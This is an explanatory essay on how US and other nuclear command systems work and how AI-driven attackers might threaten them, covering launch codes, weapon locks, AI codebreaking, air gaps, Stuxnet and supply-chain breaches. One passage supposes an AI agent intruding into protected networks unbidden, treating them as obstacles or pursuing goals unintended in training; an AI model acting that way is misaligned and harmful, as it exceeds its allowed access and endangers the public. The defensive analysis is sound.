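# Defending nuclear command and other critical systems against AI attackers

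## How nuclear command works and what an attacker could want from it

A nuclear command system consists of the people, sensors, command posts and communications through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. Specialists call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The American system grew piece by piece from the 1950s, when the United States and Canada built a chain of 57 radar stations in the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the current system at over 250 components, from infrared satellites and flying command posts to undersea cables and ordinary telephone lines. The count is approximate, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives 250 only as what "some estimate". The primer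 also cites an official projection that sustaining and modernising the system will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

The US Department of Defense assigns the nuclear command system five functions. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning produces the options for using nuclear weapons and keeps them up to date. Decision-making covers the review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving the weapons. Force direction carries out the decision, including a decision to stop, and prevents unauthorised use. Force management keeps crews trained and equipment ready. An intruder could gain something useful from any of the five, though popular accounts of nuclear hacking focus on force direction.

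### From a warning to a launch

The nuclear launch procedure is one of America's most closely kept secrets because officials have long feared that an adversary who knew it well could find ways to disrupt it, as The President and the Bomb's *Nuclear launch process* explains. What the public knows comes from official handbooks and people who once worked in the system. One of them, the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, describes a Russian missile attack and the American response minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), beginning with the Russian launch.

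About one minute later, an American satellite detects the heat of the rocket exhaust and sends the data to warning teams at several command posts. These include NORAD, the joint US-Canadian organisation that watches for attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. By the fourth minute the teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, staff bring the president and whichever advisers they can reach into an emergency conference. By the tenth minute the head of Strategic Command has described the threat and the possible responses.

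Ground radars then detect the missiles in mid-flight, between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. Because the radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, a fault that creates a false heat signal should not create a matching radar echo. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, describes this pairing of independent sources as a way to make the assessment as credible as possible. Command post staff also confirm what their displays show by talking to the sensor sites, and the commander of NORAD judges whether the information is valid.

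In Blair's scenario, the president has until about the seventeenth minute to choose a response. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers must refuse an illegal one. The president gives the decision to the command centre in the Pentagon, which checks the caller's identity against a code on a card the president carries. Officers there turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) gives the message's reported length as about 150 characters, enough for the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Sending it takes a minute or two.

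The next steps depend on the weapon. Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, and each squadron has five two-person crews in underground control centres. The crews compare the message with a sealed card from a safe, enter the plan into their computers, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together. On a submarine, the captain and executive officer take a firing key from a safe, and four officers reportedly have to take part. The missiles are ready roughly 15 minutes after the order arrives. Bombers need eight to twelve hours to reach the point where they release their weapons. If an attack destroys the fixed command centres, aircraft can take over, and one type, the E-6B, can relay orders to submarines and launch the land-based missiles itself.

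The margins are thin in Blair's timeline. The American land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

### The always/never requirement

A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when properly ordered and are never used by accident or without a proper order. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) explains why these requirements conflict. Keeping weapons ready to fire at a moment's notice makes them more likely to go off by mistake, but adding safeguards makes it more likely that they will be destroyed or disabled before anyone can use them.

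Barriers that keep intruders out of nuclear command systems can also delay valid orders. In a training session that journalists filmed for PBS's *Who's at the trigger when the president calls a nuclear strike*, two missile officers had to open padlocks to reach their launch keys. The locks were unfamiliar, someone forgot a combination, and the mock launch ran late. A Strategic Command instruction quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid message and do everything needed to carry it out. Each added barrier can lower that probability.

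The voting rule for land-based missiles is a compromise between the two demands. A launch takes votes from two of the five crews, so no single pair of officers can start a war, but the order still goes through if three crews are dead, cut off or unwilling. Many of the safeguards on the "never" side grew out of worries about insiders launching on their own. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that past reforms, and even the rule that the president alone decides, sought to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes by crews.

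Analysts disagree about how much speed the "always" half requires. A separate Congressional Research Service primer, on launch authority, reports estimates that a president might have less than 10 minutes to absorb the warning and decide. Critics want to remove the option of launching so quickly so that a president would have to wait for better information. Its defenders answer that a president can already choose to wait, that submarines would probably survive to retaliate, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence.

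US nuclear command has to operate at all times, including during and after an attack, so its defenders cannot rely on switching systems off when they suspect an intruder, as a bank can when it takes a payment system offline overnight. Nor can they keep adding checks, because a filter in a missile control centre that occasionally rejects a genuine message could disable the deterrent when it is needed.

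### Arrangements in other nuclear states

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they strike this balance differently. India and China have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, which somewhat reduces their need for haste if they keep the pledge. Britain and France run independent systems. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey for NATO's use, which ties the alliance's command arrangements to the American ones, as Chatham House's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communication* points out.

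Some differences between nuclear states affect how vulnerable they are to hacking. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that China is thought to run parts of its nuclear and conventional command through the same systems, so an attack meant for one could hit the other. A former official told Futter that the British firing chain is protected because it is "so outdated". In an NTI interview, *The Big Hack's Nuclear Implications*, Futter said the most exposed countries are those with weapons on high alert, shared command systems, regional tensions, and enemies close enough to shorten warning times. He was most worried about South Asia. Little detailed evidence is public, since other nuclear states publish far less than the United States about their faults and accidents. The lack of reports does not show that their systems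 are safe.

### The vocabulary of an intrusion

An everyday example explains most of the terms. Suppose a mistake in a popular phone's software lets a rare series of taps on the locked screen open the photo album. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. Someone who works out exactly which taps succeed every time has an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Until a repair exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The repair is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the phones whose owners install it.

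An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using computers and other tools. If someone gives an agent the locked phone and asks it to retrieve the photos, nobody has to tell it about the lock screen. It tries something, reads the result and chooses another step until it succeeds, runs out of options or someone stops it. An agent that carries out an intrusion this way is an AI attacker, whether people direct it or it acts on its own.

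Nuclear command systems, like phones, have vulnerabilities because people wrote their software. They also have protections that phones lack, above all the air gap, which is the absence of any connection to outside networks. Futter considers it almost certain that nuclear command systems have one but still calls them "by no means invulnerable". The clearest warning is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant had an air gap. By Futter's count, it relied on five flaws that nobody had yet discovered or repaired. The Department of Defense expects cyber risks to grow as it replaces old, isolated American equipment with systems that use internet protocols.

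### Four things an attacker could want

An intruder may only want to steal information. In 1986 a systems administrator named Clifford Stoll discovered that American research and military computers had been broken into by a German hacker looking for nuclear and missile defence secrets, who turned out to be working for the KGB. In 2008 a spying program, which Futter says was purportedly Russian, got into classified US military networks through an infected memory stick. Stolen designs and plans can help another country build weapons or defeat them. Knowledge of a network can also help an intruder sabotage it later. A defender who finds an intruder inside a command system often cannot tell whether the goal is spying or sabotage, and in a crisis may assume sabotage.

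A more aggressive intruder would block orders or warnings. In October 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with 50 land-based missiles, a full squadron, after a circuit card came loose. An attacker who could deliberately cause the same loss of contact, across more of the force and at a chosen time, would undermine the "always" half of the requirement without needing any launch codes.

An attacker could deceive decision-makers by showing them an attack that is not happening or hiding one that is. In Israel's 2007 air raid on a suspected Syrian nuclear site, the attackers reportedly got into the Syrian air defence system, and its operators allegedly never saw the aircraft coming. A false warning is more frightening in the nuclear case because a leader who believed it might give a real launch order. The order would pass authentication because it really came from the president, and the crews would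 be right to obey it.

The last category is unauthorised use, meaning a launch or explosion that nobody with authority ordered. People who talk about hacking the nuclear codes usually have this in mind, though stolen codes are only one possible route to it. No single set of codes fires the weapons. Knight-Boyle stresses that the code on the president's card only confirms who is calling. Other secrets prove that an order is genuine, and still others unlock the weapons. A thief with the card would also have to get past the officers at the command centre, who know the president's staff and would question an unexpected order. Unauthorised use could conceivably happen without a stolen code, for example through software that someone tampered with during manufacture. It could also result from error. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order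 as a real one.

Of these aims, Futter ranks espionage as "by far" the biggest risk. He considers states much more likely to try to disable an opponent's nuclear systems than to cause a launch, since it is hard to see what a government would gain from setting off someone else's missiles. Futter says we must assume that a hacker could fire or detonate a weapon, but calls it "very, very unlikely". The RUSI study also distinguishes likelihood from gravity, describing sabotage of nuclear systems as a much smaller part of the problem than spying but a far greater worry.

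Lindsay's analysis fits this ranking and gives a reason to fear what falls in the middle of it. A country that has secretly disabled its rival's command system cannot reveal this, because the rival would then repair the damage. The rival keeps making threats that only the attacker knows it can't carry out, and each side may prefer fighting to backing down. Lindsay considers this the most dangerous of 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation, but considers all of them very unlikely.

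Experts disagree about how large the overall threat is. Chatham House lists what a serious attack would involve: mapping the system, learning how its parts depend on one another, finding a way in, disabling the backups, and building and testing a program for equipment whose specifications are secret. The attacker would have to redo some of this work if the defenders changed the configuration. Sceptics doubt that anyone could do all this. The defenders' confidence is weak evidence either way. Officials in several countries assured Futter that nobody could hack their systems, and their certainty surprised him. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, saw no significant vulnerability in the American system but conceded in another interview that "we don't know what we don't know".

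### Three kinds of attacker

Specialists take state attackers most seriously because states have intelligence agencies, money and patience. Stuxnet took years to prepare, even though its target was an enrichment plant rather than a working nuclear force. Lindsay expects intrusions into nuclear command to come mainly from other nuclear powers, because an attacker taking such a risk will want forces of its own to fall back on if the operation fails or is discovered. In Lindsay's view, the worst pairing is a state with a small arsenal and weak computer defences facing a strong power with skilled hackers, as with North Korea and the United States.

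Criminals and terrorists rank lowest in ability. Lindsay, writing before AI agents could carry out intrusions, thought that non-state groups were "unlikely to have much capability at all". Futter thought they would find it easier, and be more likely, to provoke or deepen a crisis between nuclear states than to cause a launch themselves. AI could make Lindsay's assessment outdated, because such groups have been kept out largely by a lack of expertise, which a capable agent can supply. Other items on Chatham House's list would remain hard to get, including secret specifications and copies of the equipment to test against.

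An AI agent could also break in without any person wanting it to. It might treat a protected network as an obstacle to some unrelated task, or it might have developed goals in training that its developers never intended. Futter's ranking is of little help here because it rests largely on motive, on the grounds that governments would gain nothing from a launch that invites their own destruction. An AI has no cities to lose, and analysts can't infer its aims from alliances and rivalries. The arguments that an attack would be difficult apply better to AI. Such an agent would face the same air gaps, backups and officers with keys as a human intruder, so any estimate of the danger has to start from what AI attackers can do.

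## What the nuclear codes are and what they stop

Nuclear codes are secrets that either authenticate an order, by showing that the person giving it is entitled to, or enable a launch, by unlocking missiles and warheads. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a survey of all nine nuclear states, describes most of them as strings of two to twelve letters or digits that a person can read out or memorise. The American system has four main kinds, and each would give a thief something different.

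### The president's card

The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, produces a card for the president nicknamed the "biscuit". Lewis and Tertrais report that it is about the size of a credit card, comes in opaque film and carries letter codes that change daily. The president or an aide keeps it, and the vice president has another. When the president calls with an order, an officer at the Pentagon command centre issues a challenge and the president answers from the card. The answer is reportedly often two letters from the military alphabet, such as "Delta-Echo".

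A correct answer proves only that the caller has the current card, so a thief could pass this test but would still have to convince the officers at the command centre. Stealing the "football" briefcase would not help much either, because it holds a list of strike options and is not a transmitter. Its Russian counterpart, the Cheget, is a communication device, but Lewis and Tertrais call it neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. The Russian General Staff holds the launch codes.

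### The order and the crew's sealed cards

The Emergency Action Message carries codes of both kinds, and Strategic Command and the units that would fire keep the matching secrets on sealed cards. A valid message proves that whoever composed it had access to those secrets. Someone who recorded a message on its way to the forces would gain little if its codes work only once. Single-use codes would be sensible, but no public document confirms that the military uses them. Stealing unused codes would be the most dangerous of the four thefts, because a thief who could also get a message onto the military's own channels might send an order that crews would accept.

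The crews hold the other half of the check, a card called a sealed authenticator. When an order reaches the two officers in a missile control centre, both read it and must agree that it looks valid. They then open a safe with two locks, which neither can open alone, and take out the authenticator. They break it open and compare its code with the one in the message. If the codes differ, the order is not valid and the crew must not carry it out. If they match, the officers unlock the missiles and turn their keys. A launch normally needs votes from two crews, but Lewis and Tertrais note, citing Blair, that in some circumstances a single crew can launch up to 50 missiles.

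On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer each enter their own combination to open a double safe, which holds the authenticator and the firing key.

A thief who copied an authenticator would know part of what a genuine order must contain. But the thief would have to break its seal to copy it, which the crew should notice, and would still need a way to deliver a forged order.

Officials call arrangements like these the two-person rule, but Lewis and Tertrais find that the term has three meanings. It can mean that two people must physically act together or supply separate parts of a code, as with the missile keys. It can mean that a second authority checks the person giving the order, as in France, where a general on the president's staff reportedly confirms the order by entering a separate code. Or it can mean that launchers and warheads have separate chains of command, as one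 analyst believes they do in China. Any of these can stop one disloyal or confused person, but none does much against a false message that fools both people.

### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs because it kept weapons at bases across Europe and did not fully trust its allies with them, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). President Kennedy ordered their installation in June 1962. The military strongly opposed them, partly because it feared the locks would make weapons less reliable and partly because it resented not being trusted. The generals accepted the locks when they realised that these made the weapons more useful in war, since they could place locked weapons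 near the front line without giving the Soviets a usable bomb if they captured one.

Early permissive action links (PALs) were mechanical or electromechanical, and a skilled person could bypass them, though with difficulty. Some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Later ones contain a microprocessor and take codes of six or twelve digits. Too many wrong codes permanently disable the weapon. Bellovin, a computer security researcher without a security clearance, found no sign that anyone could bypass the newest type.

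Bellovin also inferred two design principles from published work on weapon safety. The lock must interrupt something that every weapon of its class needs to work. The vital secret must also lie outside the lock, so that a thief who takes the lock apart does not learn how to arm the weapon. These are educated guesses, and Bellovin admitted to knowing nothing definite about how PALs work.

The military keeps encrypted copies of PAL codes at air bases, and a valid order supplies what crews need to unlock the weapons. A thief would need both a weapon and its code to defeat the lock, because the weapon should disable itself after a few wrong attempts. Weapons also have other safety devices, including sensors that check whether the weapon has flown the expected path.

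Not every nuclear force has such locks. The British government said in 2007 that they were "not relevant" to its missile submarines because so many people on board have to act together. American submarines had no lock that needed an outside code until about 1997. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as the countries known to have them, and a former Pakistani official has described an enabling code divided among three people. The public record is too thin to establish whether China, India, Israel and North Korea have them. China asked for the American technology in the 1990s, and has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which serves a similar purpose but isn't possible on a submarine on patrol. The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of the technology in 1971 because it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people",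 a description quoted by Bellovin.

### Could an AI guess a code?

Suppose a thief has a locked weapon and the help of a very capable AI. If the code is chosen at random from *N* possibilities and the lock allows *n* attempts, the chance of opening it is *n/N*. A six-digit code has a million possibilities and a twelve-digit code has a trillion. The number of attempts a PAL allows is not public, but if it is ten, the thief's chance is one in 100,000 with six digits and one in 100 billion with twelve.

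The limit on attempts matters more than the length of the code. Without a limit, a machine entering one code a second would try every six-digit code in twelve days, though trying every twelve-digit code would take about 32,000 years. The lock accepts only ten guesses, so an AI that can generate a billion a second does no better than a person guessing by hand.

The president's card looks weak by comparison. If the answer really is two random letters, a single guess has a 1 in 676 chance of being right. Such a short code is tolerable because the caller is talking to people, who can notice a strange voice or situation and are unlikely to allow a second guess.

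All this assumes that the codes are random, but people don't always choose them randomly. Blair claimed that for years the Air Force set the launch code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros, for fear that crews would not have the real code when they needed it. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile. Bellovin (2004) objected in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair had confused PALs with the separate systems that control the use of missiles. Whether or not Blair was right, the 100 million possible values of an eight-digit code offer no protection if the code is one an attacker would try first.

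AI is very good at finding patterns that people leave behind. TechRadar's *What AI mostly brings is persistence* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took six hours to read a military letter from 1809 whose cipher had never been solved. It also describes a case closer to nuclear codes, involving five numbers that the National Security Agency generated as starting points for a kind of encryption. The numbers had been public for more than 25 years, and some people had long suspected that they hid a weakness. A Claude model from Anthropic traced their origins in less than half an hour. The numbers were never secret and Claude found no weakness in them, but the episode shows that AI can sometimes work out how a random-looking number was derived, which would not work on a truly random code because it isn't derived from anything.

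### Could an AI forge an order?

A forger has an advantage over someone guessing the code to a lock, because the forger may have seen a genuine order and can study it. There is a simple way to make studying it useless.

Write the order as a number *m*, smaller than some prime number *p*. Headquarters and the crew share two secret numbers, *a* and *b*, chosen at random from 0 to *p* − 1 and printed on matching sealed cards. Headquarters calculates a tag *t* and sends it with the order:

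*t* = *a·m* + *b* (mod *p*)

"Mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The crew repeats the calculation and accepts the order only if the tags match.

Suppose *p* = 101, *a* = 37 and *b* = 58. For order 12 the sum is 37 × 12 + 58 = 502, which leaves a remainder of 98 when divided by 101, so headquarters sends order 12 with tag 98. A forger intercepts it and wants to substitute order 13, whose correct tag is 34. The forger knows *p* but not *a* or *b*. If *a* were 0, *b* would have to be 98 to match the intercepted message, and the tag for order 13 would be 98. If *a* were 1, *b* would be 86 and the tag would be 99. If *a* were 2, the tag would be 100, and if *a* were 3 it would be 0. The 101 possible values of *a* produce every tag from 0 to 100 exactly once. The forger has no reason to prefer any one tag, so the chance of success is one in 101.

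The same reasoning works for any prime *p*. The tag for a different order *m′* is *t* + *a*(*m′* − *m*), which has a different value for each of the *p* possible values of *a*. A forger who has seen one valid message therefore has a 1/*p* chance of forging another, or about one in a trillion with a prime just above a trillion. Neither cleverness nor more computing power improves those odds, because *a* cannot be worked out from the intercepted message.

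The guarantee holds only if headquarters uses a new *a* and *b* for each order. Anyone who sees two different orders tagged with the same pair can subtract one tag from the other and solve for the secrets. The crew must also throw away each used card, or the forger could send the old order again. This scheme is only an illustration, because the methods that nuclear states use are secret.

There are a few hints about how the American codes work. Bellovin noted in 2004 that one radio link to submerged submarines carried one bit per minute. At that rate, a 2,048-bit digital signature, a common size for internet encryption, would take 34 hours to arrive, while an authentication tag with a trillion possible values would take 40 minutes. This suggests that the codes are short and based on shared secrets, at least for that link, although Bellovin thought other launch messages could carry digital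 signatures.

### What AI has done to ciphers

Digital signatures and most everyday encryption have no such guarantee. RSA, which protects banks and websites, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. An attacker has all the information needed and lacks only a fast enough method. Known methods would take many trillions of years, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. But nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, and AI has become very good at finding new methods in mathematics.

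Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, supervised by a person who was not an expert in the field. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

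The model also attacked AES, the most widely used cipher for data whose sender and receiver share a key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Claude made the best known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. Even so, an attacker would need the target to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, which is infeasible, and the attack does not work on the full cipher. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. Claude's first answers were that there was nothing to find, and its operator had to push it to keep trying.

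In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, AI models found new attacks on two schemes at full strength. One was KINDI, whose published security proof turned out to contain a mistake. The other was SpoC, which both encrypts and authenticates messages. Two models independently found a way to recover SpoC's secret key, which would let an attacker forge messages. Researchers discovered an attack on a third scheme, AIMer, after the models' training data ended, but no model reproduced it.

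Rumours in late November that AI had broken RSA were false. Anthropic had instead found a method for attacking the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new US standards meant to withstand quantum computers, experimental machines that could one day break RSA. The new method needs a quantum computer, and at the key sizes in use it is far slower than attacks that were already impractical. A review group of 21 cryptographers judged that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026).

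The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in the family of problems behind the two standards and became more confident in a related family that is less efficient to use. IT-Administrator also mentions that ordinary computers could run slightly faster attacks on the first family. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain puzzles must take to solve. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, rightly notes that weakening such an assumption is not the same as breaking a working cipher, but researchers had relied on this one for years before AI showed it was false.

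Experts differ mainly in how optimistic they are. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is already choosing new ciphers. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that encryption relies on at once. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying "it would be a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived unscathed. In early December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new encryption.

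None of this helps anyone guess a PAL code. Bellovin found no hint that PALs use public-key cryptography such as RSA, and their codes are too short for it. But if an AI could break the encryption on the copies of the codes at air bases, a thief who stole a copy could read the code without guessing it. If any part of the command system relies on digital signatures, an AI that could forge them might also be able to forge orders. Which ciphers these systems use is secret, so outsiders can't say how exposed the systems are.

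The review group advises combining ciphers that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace any cipher that fails. Replacement can be slow. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that many devices contain their own encryption, which organisations have to update separately. Civilian US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures.

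### What sound codes leave exposed

An attacker who cannot break a code can try to steal it. President Carter's codes once went to the cleaners in a suit, and the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Neither incident did any harm, but the one-in-a-trillion calculation doesn't apply if the forger has seen the card. Similarly, an AI that found the secret numbers on a computer would not need to break the code.

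The equipment that checks a code can also be faulty. An expert says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* that attackers rarely target the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and instead target how it is built into products. Before its work on HAWK and AES, Anthropic had used Claude to find programming errors in several major encryption libraries whose underlying mathematics was sound. A receiver that skipped the comparison of tags, because of a mistake or tampering, would accept any order.

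Codes also do not stop a genuine order from a president deceived by a false warning. Only human judgement can then stop the launch. Lewis and Tertrais cite reports that the US Navy expects its submarine captains to contact their commanders if a launch order seems out of place, and at least one captain has said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification.

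## Isolation from outside networks and where it fails

An attacker who wants to copy a code from a computer, or tamper with the equipment that checks the code, first has to reach the machine. Engineers isolate critical systems so that nobody can reach them from a distance.

The simplest method is the air gap, which stops anyone in another country from sending commands to the computer. An air gap also hampers an intruder who gets a malicious program inside by another route, because the program can't easily send back what it finds or receive new instructions.

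Some protected systems must share information with the outside world, and a one-way link lets them do so with less risk. A typical link is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The sensor cannot send light back, so no software fault can reverse the flow. An outward link lets a nuclear power station report its temperatures without accepting commands. An inward link lets a classified network receive weather forecasts without leaking secrets, though the incoming files may still be harmful. Submerged submarines similarly receive orders over very low frequency radio without replying.

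A dedicated cable joins two particular places, so an intruder who taps it reaches only those two, whereas on the internet any machine can try to contact any other. Many senior officers consider the cyber threat to today's American system low, and *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (Herbert Lin, 2021) attributes this mostly to the hardwired layout. Radio is more exposed because anyone with a suitable transmitter can send a signal to a receiver. It depends on authentication codes and on short, fixed-format messages that leave an attacker little room to send anything except an order.

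### The missile force's floppy disks

The best-known example of old hardware in the US missile force is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), one of several systems that carry Emergency Action Messages to nuclear forces. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed SACCS among the government's most outdated computers. PBS reported that it ran on a 1970s IBM machine and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks.

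The Air Force replaced the disks in June 2019 with what Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", meaning memory chips with no moving parts. Rossi, whom Insinna (2019) interviewed for *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, thought the system's age kept it secure. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address", he said, referring to the number that internet-style networks use to find a machine.

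Lin attributes this security to nuclear command's old point-to-point wiring, which the military has kept while plugging in many newer components over the years. This is more convincing than crediting the floppy disks, which cannot explain the security because they are made to carry programs from one computer to another. If Lin is right, replacing the disks made little difference to an outside attacker's chances because the wiring stayed the same.

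Old hardware offers some protection. Lin told The Record, for *Are America's nuclear systems so old they're un-hackable?*, that very few people know how to get at such systems. But AI agents may be able to supply that scarce expertise if they can get hold of the manuals and code.

Old equipment also needs constant attention. The Record found that spare parts for the IBM machine often came from eBay, where a buyer knows little about a part's history. Technicians spend hours under a microscope repairing circuit boards that the owner of a modern computer would throw away. Although the hardware is decades old, Insinna describes young Air Force programmers continually rewriting the software, including the parts that missile crews see on their screens. New code therefore regularly enters what Rossi jokingly called the Air Force's "oldest IT system".

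### What has to cross the gap

No useful system can be completely isolated. Warning computers need fresh data, software needs patches, broken parts need replacing, and people have to come in to do the work. The machine tools that shape a weapon's explosives are not directly connected to the internet, but Lin points out that someone still has to program them and supply data. A tampered file could slightly misshape the parts, though inspectors would probably notice.

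Each crossing carries a small risk, and the risks add up. If the chance that one crossing brings in something harmful is *p*, and the crossings are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* crossings does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose staff carry something into an isolated network 20 times a day, or 5,000 times in a working year, and each crossing has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an infection. The chance of at least one infection that year is about 39%. If they cut the crossings to two a day, it falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why defenders try to limit the number of crossings as well as inspect what staff bring in.

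A legitimate repair can also do damage. In November 2026, officials said that patches to the Federal Aviation Administration's communications network were a likely reason for the grounding of aircraft that month, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts not impacted* (2026). The agency had made the patches to fix problems that AI had found.

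Stuxnet, the standard example of an attack across an air gap, was apparently the work of American and Israeli intelligence. In 2009 and 2010 it made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin until they broke. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of them. Iranian officials blamed their own staff and fired scientists. The Record reports that Stuxnet had probably been in the plant's systems for a year before anyone found it. The security company Kaspersky later traced the first infections to five Iranian companies, which it thought the attackers had chosen for their links to the plant.

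The delay may be the most important lesson for defenders. The Iranians trusted the air gap so much that they looked for incompetence and did not seriously consider an attack. An isolated system therefore still needs people who look for intruders inside it, and independent measurements to check its instruments against.

Stuxnet also shows how much preparation an attacker can need to sabotage a system behind an air gap, and Lindsay expects a working nuclear command system to take even more than Natanz did. Its operators practise constantly and have several ways to send the same message, so a saboteur would have to predict how they would respond when one of those ways failed.

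The 2008 infection of classified US military networks needed much less precision. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, revealed in 2010 that someone had put an infected memory stick into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program spread unnoticed through classified and unclassified systems. Users carried it between the separated networks while doing their jobs, so the attackers did not have to defeat the separation themselves. Lynn described the program as poised to deliver operational plans to a foreign power, but did not say whether it ever did. The Pentagon banned memory sticks for over a year, and the clean-up reportedly took 14 months. Lynn called the infection a turning point in American cyber defence, and it helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

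### Suppliers and contractors

An attacker can also tamper with a product before it reaches the protected site. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations use to manage their networks. Customers who installed the update promptly, as security experts advise, gave the hackers a way into their systems. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence.

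The victims included the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and maintains American nuclear weapons. The department said the malicious code had reached only business networks. Lin was wary of this assurance because security specialists often find that networks an organisation believes to be separate are connected.

Hardware raises the same problem. One national laboratory used five-dollar commercial capacitors when it updated a nuclear warhead. They did not meet the required standard, and replacing them cost millions of dollars, according to The National Interest's *Nuclear Weapons Must Be Safe from Cyber Threats*. Nobody had sabotaged these parts, and testing caught the fault. A part altered to work normally until a chosen moment would be much harder to catch.

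Lindsay recommends making sensitive parts domestically, keeping spare supplies and checking components in more than one way. Using different designs in different places keeps a single flaw from disabling everything, but a varied system is harder to put together. The government does not always know how well its suppliers protect themselves. ASIS International's *Going Nuclear* reports that auditors found some NNSA contractors did not think they had to monitor their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

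### The 2025 breach of the weapons agency

In July 2025 hackers broke into the NNSA through a zero-day in SharePoint, Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft said that Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint flaws since at least 7 July (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). In a statement carried by Cyber Daily, the Department of Energy's press secretary said the attacks began to affect the department on 18 July. Microsoft released patches the next day, after the first victims had already been breached.

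The attacks worked only against organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers rather than in Microsoft's cloud, according to Quartz. The department said it mostly used the cloud and that the hackers had affected "a very small number of systems". One site they reached was the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. By early August, government specialists, including some from the National Security Agency, were at the plant, according to the CSO Online investigation reproduced in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*.

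The hackers got into the plant's office computers but not its production machinery, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant*. Outside specialists inferred that the machinery was probably air-gapped or otherwise isolated. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. None of these reports suggests that the hackers reached a nuclear weapon or the nuclear command system, which the Department of Defense runs.

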